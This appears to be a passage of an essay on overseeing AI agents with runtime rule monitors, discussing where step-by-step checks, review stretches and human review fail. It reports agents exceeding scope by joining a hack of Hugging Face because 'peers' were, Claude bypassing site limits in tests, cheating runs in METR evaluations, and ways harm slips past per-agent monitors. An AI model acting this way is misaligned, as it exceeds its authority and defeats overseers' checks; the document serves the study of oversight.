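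When a model's maker doesn't reveal the probabilities of all possible next words, Agent-C can't correct a call in such small pieces, so it regenerates larger parts.

In one τ-Bench case, a customer wants to return a camera, and company policy requires the agent to confirm her identity before doing anything else. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that judges other models' outputs, looked up the order immediately and disclosed its details. Agent-C detects that the trace contains no successful identity check and steers the model towards checking her identity first.

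On τ-Bench's retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The open model Qwen3-32B improved most on the retail tasks, from 25.52% to 53.31%, whereas DynaGuard reduced its score to 9.57%. These models are about a year old, but the compliance guarantee comes from the solver, so it should hold for newer ones.

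The 100% refers to the formal rules, and both rules that Kamath and colleagues print as examples differ from the company's policies. One policy lets a customer prove who she is by email address, or by name and postcode, but the printed rule accepts only the email address, so it is too strict. Another policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The printed rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so it is too lenient unless the refund tool itself checks that the card exists. Kamath and colleagues may have simplified the rules for the paper, but they call the refund rule a faithful translation. Mistakes like these are easy to make even in short rules about shopping.

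Agent-C can enforce moral constraints that depend on the order of actions, such as asking for consent before treatment, or on recorded facts, such as who owns a file. It can't enforce do-no-harm, double effect or the utilitarian principle in general, because the trace alone doesn't show whether an agent has satisfied them. Checking the next call can prevent a forbidden action, but an agent can fail in a duty, such as reporting an error, without making a forbidden call. A developer can handle this by blocking the call that ends the task until the agent has sent the report.

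### Do safe steps add up to a permissible plan?

Some principles can be checked one step at a time. If a rule forbids certain actions, a plan made only of allowed actions is permissible by definition. If a rule forbids certain states, a plan is permissible as long as it starts in an allowed state and no action or event leads to a forbidden one.

With deadline rules, however, an agent can lose the ability to comply before it breaks a rule. Suppose a clinic's agent cancels 150 appointments, one after another, and must notify every affected patient by the end of the day, but its messaging service can send only 100 messages a day. The 101st cancellation makes compliance impossible, but the agent doesn't break the rule until the day ends. To prevent this for every possible set of rules, a checker would have to determine at each step whether the agent could still comply. That is a planning problem,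 which is PSPACE-complete in general.

The utilitarian principle can also be checked one action at a time. If every action leaves the best outcome within reach, and the agent doesn't stop before reaching it, the plan ends as well as it could have. But judging even one action this way is as hard as judging the whole plan.

Under do-no-harm, a plan can fail even though each action seems harmless. An agent might answer three separate requests with a patient's age, her postcode and the date of her appointment, which together identify her. A monitor can catch the third answer if it records what the agent has already disclosed. It would still miss a robot that puts two wedges under an open gate and then fails to push it shut, because the gate is open before and after every step.

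Blocking an action can also make a permissible plan harmful. If a monitor blocks one step and the agent continues, the agent carries out a subplan, and some subplans are worse than the whole plan. Suppose a hospital's agent moves patients' records to a new system by copying each record, correcting the dose in the copy and deleting the original. If a monitor forbids deleting records, the hospital ends up with two records for each patient, with different doses, and a nurse may read the wrong one. Rejecting the whole plan at the start would at least have avoided this confusion.

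Several agents may each follow their own rules and still do harm as a group. If three agents each disclose one fact about the patient and each has its own monitor, no monitor sees all three facts. Großmann argues more generally that good behaviour by individual systems doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a group, and cites an incident in which agents at OpenAI took part in hacking the software platform Hugging Face. One of them noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

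### Choices for an overseer

An overseer can divide a long task into short stretches and review each one before the agent begins it. If a task has 200 actions and the overseer reviews them 10 at a time, the full do-no-harm test takes at most 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 simulations, while testing the whole plan at once could take about 10⁶⁰. Short stretches also suit an agent that revises its plan, because approval of a distant step may no longer apply by the time the agent reaches it.

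But testing a plan in stretches can pass a plan that violates the constraints or reject one that satisfies them. If the robot places its wedges in one stretch and pushes the gate in the next, both stretches pass even though the whole plan fails. If a stretch ends halfway through an operation, the test rejects it because the patient has a wound. Review points should therefore come where temporary harms have ended, and before any action that can't be undone. Developers often leave such points out. In one study in Dantas and colleagues' review, 55% of 18 workflows failed a policy on human approval, though a program can find this defect in under a second.

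If an agent's actions are reversible, the overseer can look at what happened instead of predicting it. An agent can write emails as drafts, work on a copy of a database, or move files to a folder that the system empties after 30 days. Finding out whether an agent could return to an earlier state is itself a planning problem, so it is better to save a copy beforehand. The overseer can also run the subplans that matter on a saved copy, without a separate model of the software.

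Actions that affect people are harder to reverse. Restoring a database doesn't make anyone forget a diagnosis they have read, and a refund doesn't give back a missed holiday. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is sensible for testing, where an agent can work on copies of websites, but an agent that books real flights needs access to the live sites.

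A restricted rule language makes the remaining checks quick and lets people read what they are approving. A developer can test a rule on example runs before using it. A run with one early report and three later errors would have exposed the faulty translation of "report every error". But the language can't express some of what people care about. An overseer may mistakenly treat the rules as covering everything that matters morally, because they are the part with a reliable check.

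It makes sense to send plans that the quick checks can't settle to people, because models are still weak at this kind of judgement. Faisal reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own evaluations are an example of how to divide the work between models and people. METR collects about 1,000 runs for each model and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may involve cheating. Several people then examine the flagged runs. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, which is too slow for an agent that needs an answer before its next action.

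Human reviewers can't search 10⁹⁰ subplans either, but they can notice that the model lacks a fact, decide which baseline is fair, or pick out the few alternatives worth simulating. They can also send back a plan that is too complicated to judge and ask for a simpler one. The agent that moves patients' records could transfer one ward at a time and keep the originals locked until a nurse has confirmed the doses. This takes longer, so a reviewer has to weigh the delay against the harm the simpler plan is meant to prevent.
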